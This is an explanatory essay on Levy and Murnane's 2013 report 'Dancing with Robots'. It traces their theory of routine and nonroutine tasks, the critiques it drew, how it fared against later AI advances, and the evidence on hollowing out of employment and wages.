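# Frank Levy and Richard Murnane's "Dancing with Robots" (2013)

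## The report and the 2004 account it revised

*Dancing with Robots* (2013), by Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, is a report on how computers change the work people do and the education they need to do it. Levy, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Murnane, a professor at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, are labor economists. By 2013 they had spent well over a decade studying which parts of a job a computer can take over.

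"Dancing with Robots" is part of *NEXT*, a series of papers by academics commissioned by Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank. Third Way wanted to know how the American middle class could stay prosperous amid globalization and technological upheaval, and to challenge some assumptions on its own side of politics. In their foreword, Third Way's president, Jonathan Cowan, and Elaine Kamarck, a scholar there, concluded from the paper that computers had done as much as competition from China to hollow out American employment. Employment hollows out when the share of jobs in middle-paid occupations shrinks and the shares in low- and high-paid occupations grow.

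Levy and Murnane argue that computers will not cause mass unemployment in the foreseeable future. They expect computers to take over work that people can reduce to rules, leaving people to solve unfamiliar problems, interpret and pass on new information, and do physical work that is hard to program. They warn that too few young Americans will have the education for the well-paid jobs that remain.

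### A warning from 1964

The report opens with a forecast that went wrong, from a memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Lyndon Johnson on March 22 of that year. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*. They described three revolutions, in nuclear weapons, human rights and "cybernation," their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. They expected cybernation to yield almost unlimited output with less and less human labor.

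The committee argued that because most Americans earn the right to consume by holding a job, people who lost their jobs to machines would be able to buy little. The goods they would have bought would go unmade, and still more people would lose work. The committee thought this had already begun. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, yet official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent, and the committee estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count. It concluded that the country had to stop relying on jobs as the main way of distributing income.

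Levy and Murnane call this warning half right. It was wrong about unemployment, as the American economy had added 74 million jobs since 1964, but right about upheaval, because computers did change which jobs exist, what skills they require and what they pay. The jobs figure doesn't fully answer the committee. The population grew too, and the committee was also concerned about people who had given up looking for work, whom a count of jobs leaves out. Still, an economy with ever less use for human labor would not have added that many jobs.

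The committee also came closer to the report's thesis than Levy and Murnane acknowledge. It cited the then labor secretary, who had said that the new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma, and that the labor force was splitting into people with wanted skills and people whom the economy was permanently shutting out. On this point, the two documents differ mostly in their remedies, since the committee wanted to change how people receive income and Levy and Murnane want to change what people can do.

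*The New Division of Labor* (2004), an earlier book by Levy and Murnane, begins with the same memo and explains why the forecast failed. The committee, like many computer scientists of its time, expected computers soon to handle every kind of information processing humans do, but they turned out to handle only some kinds. The mistake was easy to make because a computer of 1964 could already play a good game of chess, and few people suspected that crossing a crowded room would be harder to program.

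Even if computers take over only some tasks, many people could be left without work, so the argument must also address demand. The two economists told Bautz (2004), in a Harvard article also titled *The New Division of Labor*, that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. Half of American workers farmed in 1880. Anyone told then that 3 percent would one day be enough would have expected mass unemployment, but people moved into hundreds of jobs that did not exist in 1880. The analogy is reassuring only if the new jobs include tasks that people still do better than machines, so the argument depends mostly on the account of what computers cannot do.

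### Tasks rather than jobs

That account divides jobs into tasks, or separate units of work. Levy and Murnane use the example of washing dishes, which has six tasks: clearing the table, applying soap and hot water, scrubbing, rinsing, drying, and stacking the dishes in the cabinet. A dishwasher does the middle four, but a person still has to clear the table and put the dishes away, so the machine changes the job without eliminating it.

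The dishwasher is a substitute in those four tasks because it does them in a person's place. Airport kiosks substitute for desk agents in issuing boarding passes, while the agents still rebook passengers and trace lost bags. A computer can also be a complement, which makes a person better at a task. Levy and Murnane describe a surgeon inserting a coil into an aneurysm next to a patient's brain. Continuous X-ray images on a screen make this far less risky than working from one picture taken beforehand, but the operation still requires all of the surgeon's skill.

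Whether computers substitute for people at a task depends largely on whether the task is routine. In this technical sense, a task is routine if rules describe it well, however much training or concentration it used to take. A task that any adult does without thinking may be nonroutine, because nobody can write down how to do it.

### The 2003 paper and the book

Levy and Murnane worked out this distinction with David Autor, another MIT economist, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They counted a task as routine if machines could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. For other tasks, such as driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled check, they cited the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell." In a footnote, they set aside pattern-recognizing software, such as neural networks, as still under development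 and of little importance to the computer revolution so far.

They then crossed routine and nonroutine with mental and manual work, and made a prediction for each combination.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers substitute for people on a large scale. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Computers strongly complement people. |
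| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers substitute for people on a large scale. | Janitorial work, truck driving. Computers do little of either. |

A small model explains why cheap computers should make some human work more valuable. It covers every combination in the table except nonroutine manual work, and sets output as

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R and L_N are routine and nonroutine labor, C is computer capital, and β lies between 0 and 1. Since the model simply adds C to routine labor, a computer is a perfect stand-in for a routine worker, and no employer will pay the worker more than the computer costs for the same output. As computing gets cheaper, the routine wage falls with it. Nonroutine labor multiplies the sum in the brackets, so each addition of cheap routine input makes an hour of nonroutine work worth more. A lawyer with a fast and complete search of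 the legal literature, for instance, does better research. Workers then move out of routine tasks if they are good enough at the other kind to gain by it.

To test this, Autor and colleagues matched the Labor Department's ratings of what each occupation demands with data on who worked in each one from 1960 to 1998. They set the 1960 average for each kind of task at the 50th percentile. By 1998, the average for nonroutine work with other people, such as managing and persuading, had risen to the 62nd percentile, while routine mental work had fallen to the 44th. The shifts away from routine work came mainly in industries that computerized quickly, and they were small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. That timing is good evidence for the theory, though not proof. The three economists acknowledge that the ideal experiment would need two identical economies, only one of them with cheap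 computers.

The 2004 book explained the theory in plain prose and named the two kinds of nonroutine mental work that pay well. Expert thinking means solving new problems that no rules cover. Researchers do it, and so do mechanics facing a fault that is not in the manual and chefs inventing a dish. Complex communication means conveying a particular interpretation of information. In the interview with Bautz, Levy and Murnane gave the example of a student who gets a calculus lesson from the web. She has the information, but it takes a good teacher to make sure she understands it. Similarly, a good salesperson keeps changing her argument as she watches the customer's face. Neither skill is limited to the professions. "There are very educated people with dirty hands," Levy said in MIT News' *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*.

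Levy and Murnane also made a forecast in the book. They granted that computer scientists would keep shifting the boundary between human and computer work, but they expected the shift to continue in the same direction, making expert thinking and complex communication increasingly important as sources of well-paid human work. People without the right skills would drop down to compete for unskilled jobs at declining wages. This forecast holds only as long as computers remain bad at expert thinking and complex communication.

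### The left turn, Google's car and Watson

One of the book's examples of a task that people could do and computers could not was a truck driver turning left against oncoming traffic. Levy and Murnane thought that a video camera and other sensors could capture the constant stream of sights, sounds and touch that the driver processes. But the driver has to weigh so much at once that they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the turn. This was the obstacle Polanyi had described, since drivers cannot spell out how they make the turn and so a programmer has no rules to write down.

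In their 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*, Erik Brynjolfsson, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, and Andrew McAfee used this passage to argue against Levy and Murnane. WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* reprints a long excerpt from the book. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede that the evidence in 2004 favored Levy and Murnane. That year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles through the Mojave Desert. The course was 142 miles long, according to *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, the version of their argument published in MIT Sloan Management Review. The best entrant covered less than eight miles, even though there was no oncoming traffic.

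Six years later Google announced that its modified Toyota Priuses had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement, and more than 140,000 with only minor input from the person behind the wheel. The cars carried video cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Google's software combined their readings with road data the company had already collected for its maps. It controlled the car based on the rules of the road and on what nearby objects probably were and where they were heading.

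Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that the challenge of driving on populated roads had "largely been met." That was generous, given how few of its miles the fleet had driven without help. They also overstated the claim they were attacking. They wrote that the 2004 book "asserts that it is not automatable," but in the lines they quote, Levy and Murnane said only that putting such knowledge into software was "at present" enormously difficult, and that computers could not "easily" replace truck drivers. Those hedges keep the passage literally defensible, but its broader point holds up less well, since Levy and Murnane had chosen driving because it looked so far out of reach.

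"Dancing with Robots" used Watson as its main example for complex communication. Watson was an IBM supercomputer built to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of puns and other wordplay. IBM had loaded it with hundreds of millions of documents, including encyclopedias and newspaper stories. For each clue, Watson ran several searches, drew three to five hundred possible answers from the results, and searched again for evidence about each one. A machine-learning program then weighted the evidence scores and ranked the answers, with a measure of confidence. In February 2011, Watson played the two most successful contestants in the show's history in a televised tournament and finished with more than three times the money of its nearest opponent.

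Playing *Jeopardy!* well requires complex communication, according to WBUR's excerpt, but rather little of it by the 2004 book's definition. Watson had to extract the meaning of a clue, which is hard, but it never had to persuade anyone or notice that a listener had misunderstood. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give a better example in GeoFluent, a program that translated online chat between customers and a company's staff, although the people still did the explaining. In one company's test, about 90 percent of the people on both sides found the translations clear enough to act on.

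The other human strength on Brynjolfsson and McAfee's list was pattern recognition, where Levy and Murnane had listed expert thinking. The two overlap if much of what experts do is recognize patterns, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee suspect. They describe a doctor's intuition about a patient as advanced subconscious pattern recognition, and they note that IBM was already adapting Watson to medical diagnosis. Diagnosis was one of the nonroutine tasks in the 2003 paper. If they are right about doctors, expert thinking was much less secure from automation than it appeared in the 2004 book.

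Brynjolfsson and McAfee's larger argument was about how fast computers improve, which they illustrated with an old story. The inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and twice as many on each square after that. The first 32 squares hold about four billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field, but the full board would hold a pile bigger than Mount Everest. Brynjolfsson and McAfee started their own count in 1958, when American statisticians first listed information technology as a category of business investment, and assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings take 48 years, which puts the start of the second half of the board in 2006, with the self-driving car and Watson among its first results. That date depends on the starting year, and the rate of doubling can't be used to predict which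 task computers will master next. Still, the argument was a fair reason to distrust a boundary that Levy and Murnane had drawn from the software of 2004. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves said only that humans still held the high ground "for now."

Levy and Murnane do not mention either critic in the text of the 2013 report, but they do discuss Watson and Google's car, and they quietly widen the meaning of "routine." In the 2003 paper, the word covered only tasks that a machine could do by following explicit instructions. By 2013 it also covers tasks that a computer can do with statistical rules estimated from past cases, so a task can be routine even if nobody can say how it is done.

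## What a computer needs before it can do a task

Levy and Murnane base the wider meaning of "routine" on two premises. The first is that all human work, including manual work, involves processing information. An analyst reads a spreadsheet, a farmer looks at the sky for signs of rain, and a carpenter feels how the hammer hits the nail. The second is that computers execute rules. A rule can be a piece of arithmetic or a conditional instruction, such as shutting off the sprinklers if more than half an inch of rain fell in the past day.

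Levy and Murnane conclude that a computer can take over a task when two conditions hold. The Information Condition is that people can identify all the information needed for the task and acquire it in a form computers can process. The Processing Condition is that rules can express how to turn that information into a decision or an action.

Levy and Murnane introduce the two conditions as enough for a computer to replace a person at a task, but mostly use them as requirements, explaining each thing computers can't do by saying that one of the conditions isn't met. The conditions are more convincing as requirements, because software with complete instructions for plastering a wall would still need an arm that could do the work, and an employer would still have to find the machine cheaper than a plasterer.

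### Written rules and estimated rules

Deductive rules are logical steps that a programmer writes out in advance. For example, an airport kiosk checks whether the name on a credit card matches a name in the reservation database. If it does, the kiosk looks for a seat assignment. Otherwise it sends the passenger to a desk agent, so the programmers don't have to foresee everything that could go wrong.

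Inductive rules are for tasks where nobody can write such steps. Levy and Murnane's main example is Desktop Underwriter, software from the mortgage company Fannie Mae that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. A poor credit rating and low savings both make default likelier, but no series of yes-or-no questions captures how much each one matters. Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, explain how Fannie Mae's statisticians dealt with this. They took a large sample of past mortgages, with fourteen items from each application and a record of whether the borrower had defaulted within four years. They then estimated a logit model, a standard equation for outcomes that either happen or don't:

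ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the fourteen items and the b's are weights. "Training" means finding the weights that best fit the old cases. The finished equation gives a probability for each new applicant, and a mortgage broker decides whether the risk is acceptable.

An inductive rule depends heavily on the cases used to derive it. Fannie Mae's sample included only mortgages that lenders had approved, so it had no information about the people they had turned down. Levy and Murnane say this didn't seem to matter much in practice, but the same weakness matters a great deal for other tasks.

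In the 2005 paper, Levy and Murnane already counted neural networks among the inductive rules. A neural network is a program made of many connected equations, with weights that a computer estimates from examples. Their theory therefore included statistical learning five years before Google announced its self-driving car, so they did not add it to answer their critics.

### Changing the task to suit the machine

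Companies can also simplify a task until a computer can do it by following rules, which Levy and Murnane call imposing structure. In 2013, software was bad at processing a chatty email ordering a novel, partly because people forget titles and misspell authors' names. Amazon instead gives customers a button to click, a box to check if the book is a gift, and a labeled field for their last name. Similarly, car frames and windshields sit in precise positions at Ford's Louisville plant, which makes the robot arm's task much simpler.

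Whether a task is routine therefore depends partly on how people have arranged it. Some of the savings also come from shifting work to Amazon's customers, who now do what an order clerk used to do.

Faster computers and more data reduce the need for structure. IBM's Shoebox, a sensation at the Seattle World's Fair in 1962, could recognize 16 words. By 2013, Apple's assistant Siri could tell a basketball fan the score when asked in ordinary speech.

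### Dogs, softballs and radiator fans

When asked "Can a dog jump over a house?", Siri recognized the words and that they formed a question, but replied with a list of kennels. Levy and Murnane blame a lack of common sense, meaning the thousands of facts too obvious for anyone to notice, such as that a dropped hammer falls down and not sideways.

In Levy and Murnane's driving example, a softball rolls into the street ten feet in front of a car. The laser in a collision-avoidance system detects a ball three and a half inches across, which poses little danger. An experienced driver brakes because she knows that a child may be running after it. They treat this as a failure of the Information Condition, since the computer lacks a fact that the task requires.

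That isn't quite right, since a programmer could easily add the fact about children and balls. Common sense is hard because nobody can list all such facts or say beforehand which one will matter, and picking out the relevant one is a processing problem. The two conditions are therefore harder to tell apart than their names suggest. Levy and Murnane have the same trouble with Siri, first attributing its mistake to the inductive rules that turn words into meaning, and later to missing common sense.

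A clearer example of a task that fails the Processing Condition is a three-year-old crossing a crowded room to take an apple from a bowl. Her eyes receive a flat pattern of light, and her brain has to work out from it where the legs, the couch and the fruit are, and then how to move. She does this easily, but programmers have found it very hard to put into software.

The condition also fails when the people writing the rules didn't anticipate a problem. A technician at a Honda dealership in Michigan, whom Levy and Murnane call Arthur Edwards, passed on the story of a car whose air conditioning worked on the road but blew warm air at traffic lights. The compressor was fine, there was enough refrigerant, the fans came on at the right time and the electrical signals looked normal. But the car had been in a front-end collision, and whoever repaired it had swapped the power and ground wires to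 the radiator fan. At a stop, the fan ran backwards and blew the radiator's heat onto the air conditioner's condenser.

To solve problems like this, Levy and Murnane say, mechanics need broad knowledge of cars, conversations with other technicians, and metacognition, the ability to notice that one approach isn't working and switch to another. They contrast this with structured questions, which computers can answer. They mention Watson here only in one parenthesis, even though Brynjolfsson and McAfee had used it to challenge Levy and Murnane's account of communication. Grouping Watson with structured questions also understates what it could do, because *Jeopardy!* has a fixed format but its clues can be about almost anything.

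### Why driving stayed on the human side

In the 2004 book, Levy and Murnane thought sensors could supply the information for a truck driver's left turn, and the problem was finding the rules. In their 2005 paper, adapted from the book, they still saw that problem, but also thought it could be very hard even to represent what the driver sees, hears and feels through the brake pedal and steering wheel. Their chart of human information processing lists the left turn, along with writing a legal brief, among tasks for which nobody can state the rules. They called these tasks "pure pattern recognition" and said they were beyond rules "at least today."

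Levy (2010), in *How Technology Changes Demands for Human Skills*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), restates both conditions in almost the same words. His main example of what computers could not do was a doctor's diagnosis.

In 2013, Levy and Murnane named the two conditions but mainly changed the examples, replacing the left turn in their chart with moving furniture into an apartment. They still classed driving as work for humans. In discussing the softball, they treat common sense as the obstacle. Later they list "safely driving a truck" as a nonroutine manual task because it takes visual recognition and fine muscle control. These reasons could all be true at once, but the reason kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same, which suggests that Levy and Murnane were relying less on the two conditions than on what computers could not yet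 do.

Levy and Murnane pointed out that Google's car relied on hand-edited digital maps of the few roads where Google was testing it, with a human driver for emergencies. Google had imposed structure on the road. David Autor developed this point in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), where he repeated a joke among computer scientists that Google's car drives on maps rather than roads. He described two ways to automate work whose rules nobody can state. Engineers can control the environment so that a machine needs less flexibility, or have the machine learn from examples.

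The answer was fair, but driving did not seem beyond computers for long. In 2013, Levy and Murnane listed safe truck driving as work that computers could not do. Only five years later, Levy's *Computers and populism* (2018) sketched the near-term development of several technologies, including autonomous long-distance trucks.

### The limits in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was selling rides in driverless cars in several American cities. The cars turn left across traffic, but they still use detailed maps, and staff can advise them remotely in unclear situations, so some of the structure that Levy and Murnane described remains. In trucking, Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, although it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

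The theory has failed more clearly on common sense. Today's chatbots can answer the question about the dog without difficulty. In *The Future of Work*, a mid-2010s essay, Levy wrote that computers could not yet hold intelligent conversations on randomly chosen topics. He argued that people move easily from one problem to a related one, and that until computers could do the same, he would not worry about AI matching the full range of human intelligence. Chatbots can now converse on almost any topic. They got most of their common sense from enormous amounts of text, so engineers never had to work out how to write it into software.

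Diagnosis is a good test because Levy was specific about it in 2010. He divided it into two tasks. The first is getting information out of the patient, who may avoid eye contact or mention a stomach pain only on the way out the door. The second is combining that information with the patient's history, the medical literature and experience of past cases, which he said computers could not do because there are no step-by-step rules for it. In a study from October 2026, Microsoft tested an AI system on the second task. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians 36 percent. The study is strong evidence that a computer can construct a diagnosis. It is much weaker evidence that a computer can get the truth from a nervous patient, since a simulated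 case has no body language to read.

Legal briefs have been on the human side in every version of the chart. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) used billing records from large law firms to study how lawyers spend their time. Legal writing took up 11 percent of lawyers' hours at firms with more than a thousand lawyers and 18 percent at smaller ones. Software could already write sports stories and short memos on questions of law, but Remus and Levy did not conclude that it would soon write briefs. According to the Future of Work Hub, Levy's reason was that a persuasive legal document may need a novel argument. He told the reporter Pat Murphy that existing technology could automate only about 13 percent of corporate lawyers' work, even if firms adopted all of it at once.

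Remus and Levy were looking about a decade ahead, and language models could draft a complete brief well before that decade ended. The drafts are fluent but not always reliable, and American judges have fined lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases the software had invented. Computers can now do much of the writing, but a lawyer still has to check it and take responsibility for it.

Results in mathematics are the hardest to reconcile with Levy and Murnane's argument. In his 2010 paper, Levy said that computers could apply the rules of algebra but could not look at a messy problem and decide which rules to apply. An open problem in mathematics is harder still, because nobody knows whether existing methods will solve it. In 2026, AI systems solved many such problems, including some of the most famous in the field.

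Computers have made less progress with the child and the apple. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, the kind of unfamiliar rooms Levy and Murnane had in mind. But the robots made mistakes that a person would not, and tidying a room for a demonstration is much easier than cleaning houses commercially.

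### Whether neural networks follow rules

Nobody wrote down the rules by which a neural network recognizes a pedestrian or drafts a brief. One could argue that this refutes the Processing Condition, or that the trained network is itself the rule.

Remus and Levy defend the view that the network is the rule, using the example of a judge who hears malpractice cases. They propose predicting the judge's decisions with an equation:

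Yᵢ = β₁X₁ᵢ + β₂X₂ᵢ + … + εᵢ

Y is 1 if the plaintiff wins case i and 0 if the defendant does. The X's are the characteristics of the case, the β's are weights estimated from the judge's past decisions, and ε is an error term for what the equation misses. Levy and Murnane argue that if the equation fits well, the judge has been following a tacit procedure that treats similar cases alike, so the work was routine even if it never felt that way to the judge. As Polanyi said, people can't state everything they know, but a statistical model can recover some of it from what they do.

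In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) instead keeps the 2003 meaning of "routine" and uses Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to separate AI from traditional computing. On this view, the old theory describes traditional computing, and explaining AI requires a new theory.

Remus and Levy are technically right that a trained network counts as a rule, since it is a very large set of equations that a computer executes. But if every trained network counts as a rule, the Processing Condition means little more than that computers can do whatever someone manages to get them to do. In 2005, writing a brief looked like a task without rules. Now that software can draft one, a defender of the theory can say that the rules existed and nobody had found them yet. The same defense would work for any task, so the condition no longer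 helps predict which task computers will be able to do next.

Remus and Levy partly avoid this problem by adding two limits. First, the task must have some underlying structure. No equation will predict a judge who decides identical cases differently, though a human forecaster would struggle too. Second, new cases must be broadly similar to the old ones. A model trained only on cases with female plaintiffs may predict wrongly when the plaintiff is a man. Remus and Levy noted that autonomous vehicles had trouble with road hazards missing from their training data.

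The similarity requirement leads to predictions that were reasonable for the software of 2017. They look weaker now that AI has solved problems that had no earlier solution to copy. The new proofs could still be counted as similar to old ones because they combine familiar methods, but that would make "similar" as vague as "rule."

It may be more useful to ask how easily a computer can practice a task. Mathematicians often have no rules for finding a proof, but a program can use deductive rules to check a finished proof line by line, so an AI system can make many attempts and find out which ones work. For conversation and legal argument, it can learn from vast amounts of text. There is far less data on what hands feel and do while clearing a stranger's kitchen, and a robot that practices there may break the dishes. Ease of practice fits the pattern of recent years better than the Processing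 Condition does, but it is an explanation after the fact, and Autor's slides still list which tasks AI can newly automate as an open question.

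## The kinds of work left to people, and the employment evidence

Levy and Murnane use the two conditions to predict which work people will still do. They sort work into five types of task.

| Type of task | What it involves | Example | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solving unstructured problems** | Tackling problems that have no rules-based solution | A plumber fixing a complicated fault in an old house | Complement people |
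| **Working with new information** | Making sense of new information, to solve a problem or influence someone's decision | A biology teacher explaining how cells divide | Complement people |
| **Routine cognitive** | Mental work that rules describe well | Calculating someone's tax | Substitute for people |
| **Routine manual** | Physical work that rules describe well | Counting pills into containers | Substitute for people |
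| **Non-routine manual** | Physical work that needs visual recognition and fine muscle control | Setting gems in engagement rings | Little effect |

Levy and Murnane call it "a safe bet" that human work will center on solving unstructured problems, working with new information and doing non-routine manual tasks. They expect computers and low-wage workers abroad to do the rest.

Classifying tasks by type takes judgment. Levy and Murnane list assembling book orders in an Amazon warehouse as routine manual work. But Autor wrote in his 2014 paper that no affordable robot could do a warehouse picker's job, because it takes too much dexterity and skill at recognizing objects. Amazon had bought a company whose robots carry whole shelves to a person, who takes out the item a laser points to. Such disagreements affect the employment evidence, which depends on which occupations are counted as work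 that computers can do.

### Conveying information, at home and abroad

Levy and Murnane count working with information among the kinds of work left to people, even though computers exchange information easily, because information is ambiguous and the person receiving it may not understand it as the sender meant it. They call this kind of work "unscripted communication" in a short summary of the report, *How Computers Are Transforming American Jobs* (2013).

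Their example is a Verizon employee they call Anthony Ashton, who had worked as a customer service associate. A caller says the television has no picture. The associate has digital readings on a screen, but also has to work out from the conversation what equipment the customer owns and how it is connected. The associate may be able to fix a fault in the set-top box remotely, but a bad cable needs a technician's visit.

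The hardest case is a fault in the customer's own equipment, which Verizon doesn't repair. The customer can't tell whether the associate is telling the truth or avoiding responsibility. Ashton would ask whether the television was on, or whether it was set to the DVD player instead. Even after finding the fault, he said, "you have to convince them and that's a hard part of the job." A script could cover many of his questions, but it would help much less with a customer who didn't believe the answer.

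Companies had already sent heavily scripted call center work to India and given some of it to software. Levy and Murnane point out that both are possible once a task is written as step-by-step rules, because a programmer can code the rules and a manager can explain them to a worker 5,000 miles away. Assembly work likewise went both to robots and to China.

Computers can also change the work done under the same job title. In 1976, the Labor Department's *Occupational Outlook Handbook* described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties, and many spent the whole day typing and filing. Then word processors led professionals to type their own letters, and electronic documents cut the time spent filing. The 2000 edition described secretaries who trained new staff and did research on the internet.

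The secretary's job became more interesting but also much less common. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that secretarial jobs and back-office jobs such as billing had fallen by more than half as a share of employment since 1990. The handbook's description of the new job does not cover what happened to the typists who didn't get one.

### The shrinking middle

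Levy and Murnane test their theory by comparing how fast occupations grew. Adult employment in the United States rose by about 49 percent between 1979 and 2009. If computers were replacing people, occupations with many routine tasks should have grown more slowly than that. Occupations that grew faster should be ones whose work computers can't do, and perhaps ones where computers help the workers.

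Levy and Murnane ranked occupations by average pay and compared their shares of employment in the two years. Shares fell in the middle, among machine operators, production and repair workers, and office staff. They rose at the low end in personal care, food preparation and cleaning, and at the high end in technical, professional and managerial work. Autor's figures show that sales, office, production and operator jobs fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Middle-paid occupations also lost share from 1993 to 2010 in all 16 European countries he examined.

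The hollowing out is real, but it is weak evidence for the theory. Some occupations always grow more slowly than average, and Levy and Murnane already knew which ones had shrunk when they judged which had been routine. The 2003 paper tested the theory better because it used independent job ratings and compared industries.

Offshoring is a further problem because it too removes rule-based work from the middle and spares cleaners and cooks, who have to be where their customers are. Levy and Murnane acknowledge several causes and say only that the hollowing out is "consistent with" computer substitution. Autor explains that the two causes are hard to separate because computers make it cheaper to coordinate production in distant countries, so some offshoring is itself an effect of computers. This comparison therefore can't support Third Way's claim in the foreword that computers mattered as much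 as China.

Bank tellers are a clearer case, because banks can't move counter work abroad. Automated teller machines (ATMs) took over much of the handling of deposits and withdrawals. Levy and Murnane report that the number of tellers grew by 8 percent between 1990 and 2011, while total employment grew by 18 percent. The slower growth fits their prediction, but it is striking that the number grew at all. The economist James Bessen explained that ATMs cut the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch from about 20 to 13, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

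Teller employment later stopped growing and fell from about 560,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), as customers moved to banking by phone and banks closed branches. Employment in an occupation can therefore stay high for decades after a machine takes over its main task, then fall quickly for a different reason.

### Tasks measured through occupations

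Levy and Murnane also worked with Autor on an index of how much of each type of task American workers did between 1960 and 2009. Its method comes from the 2003 paper, whose measures Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, brought up to date shortly before the report appeared. Leaving out the conversion to percentiles, the calculation is a weighted average:

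T_k(t) = Σ_j s_j(t) × r_jk

Here s_j(t) is the share of workers in occupation j in year t, and r_jk is a fixed rating of how much that occupation involves task k. Because the ratings are fixed, the index changes only when the mix of occupations changes. Suppose an economy has only secretaries, who rate 8 for routine cognitive work, and managers, who rate 2. If secretaries fall from 50 to 40 percent of workers, the average falls from 5 to 4.4.

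Both kinds of routine work declined steadily from 1970. The amount of work spent solving unstructured problems and working with new information rose until 2000, then held level for a decade.

Levy and Murnane say the index understates the change because it misses shifts within jobs, such as the secretary's. That is true only if most jobs changed in the same direction. Handel (2020), in *Job Skill Requirements*, warns that an occupational title stands for an "indeterminate bundle" of skills. A warehouse picker's job becomes more routine under the same title when the picker no longer searches the shelves but reaches where a laser points.

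Nonroutine mental work stayed level in the decade after 2000. This is a bigger difficulty for Levy and Murnane, and they mention it only briefly. Computers kept getting cheaper, so by their account this work should have kept gaining. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that demand for such work reversed around 2000, and that highly skilled workers then took jobs lower down the occupational ladder and pushed less educated workers out of them. As Autor describes their model, companies need many problem-solvers while they are installing a new technology and fewer once it is running.

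This doesn't necessarily contradict the index, which counts people in occupations and doesn't measure employers' demand for them. If the number of graduates grows but the share of jobs that suit them doesn't, more graduates have to settle for other work. Autor found signs of this between 1999 and 2012, when the share of college-educated workers in professional, managerial and technical jobs fell by more than one percentage point and the share in low-paid service jobs rose by 1.5 points.

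Autor doubted that the technology had matured, because investment in it would then have leveled off. Instead, investment in information processing equipment and software fell by one percentage point of GDP between 2000 and 2002. He thought it more likely that the end of the dot-com bubble had depressed demand for skilled workers. Later figures favor his view. Deming and colleagues found that jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, which would be unlikely if demand for problem-solvers had fallen permanently.

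### The dispute over wages

Levy and Murnane say the loss of routine work pushed many high school graduates into lower-paying service jobs. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013), in *Don't Blame the Robots*, accept that technology changes the mix of occupations but deny that this explains growing wage inequality. They wrote the paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, and the Center for Economic and Policy Research.

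Their first argument is about timing. Since the 1950s, well-paid occupations had been gaining share of employment and middle-paid ones had been losing it. Yet wages rose quickly at all levels until the late 1970s, when inequality began to climb. In a blog post with the same title, Schmitt (2013) argued that it is hard to blame the steady shift in occupations for the later change in inequality.

According to Deming and colleagues, the blue-collar share of employment held roughly steady until 1960, and office and administrative jobs grew rapidly between 1940 and 1970. A large part of the middle was therefore still expanding in the decades when, on Schmitt's account, it was already declining.

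The argument about pay within occupations is stronger. Total wage inequality consists of differences in average pay between occupations and differences in pay among people in the same occupation. Schmitt reports that, even with more than 250 detailed occupations, the differences between them explained a smaller share of inequality in the 2000s than before. A theory about which occupations grow explains little about why pay increasingly varies among people with the same job title.

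Pay did not follow employment either. In *Technological Change and Occupational Trends Do Not Explain Wage Inequality*, the Economic Policy Institute's press release about the paper, the three economists report that low-wage service work had a stable share of employment in the 1990s while its wages rose markedly. In the 2000s, its share grew faster than in any earlier decade they studied, but its real wages fell.

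Autor answered in two long footnotes. He agreed that changes in official job categories make fully consistent counts over several decades impossible. But he called the paper's occupational patterns anomalous, and said that its late date for the growth of service work conflicted with all other research he knew of that used up-to-date categories. He wrote that the data left no doubt that workers without college degrees had moved from routine jobs into service jobs.

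Autor concedes more on wages. Service jobs need little training, so people who lose routine work can move into them easily, and the extra competition holds down pay. Wages at the bottom rose in the 1990s because employers were short of workers. Autor therefore thinks hollowing out can affect wages but need not raise them at both the top and the bottom, and he leaves readers to judge how much it explains about inequality.

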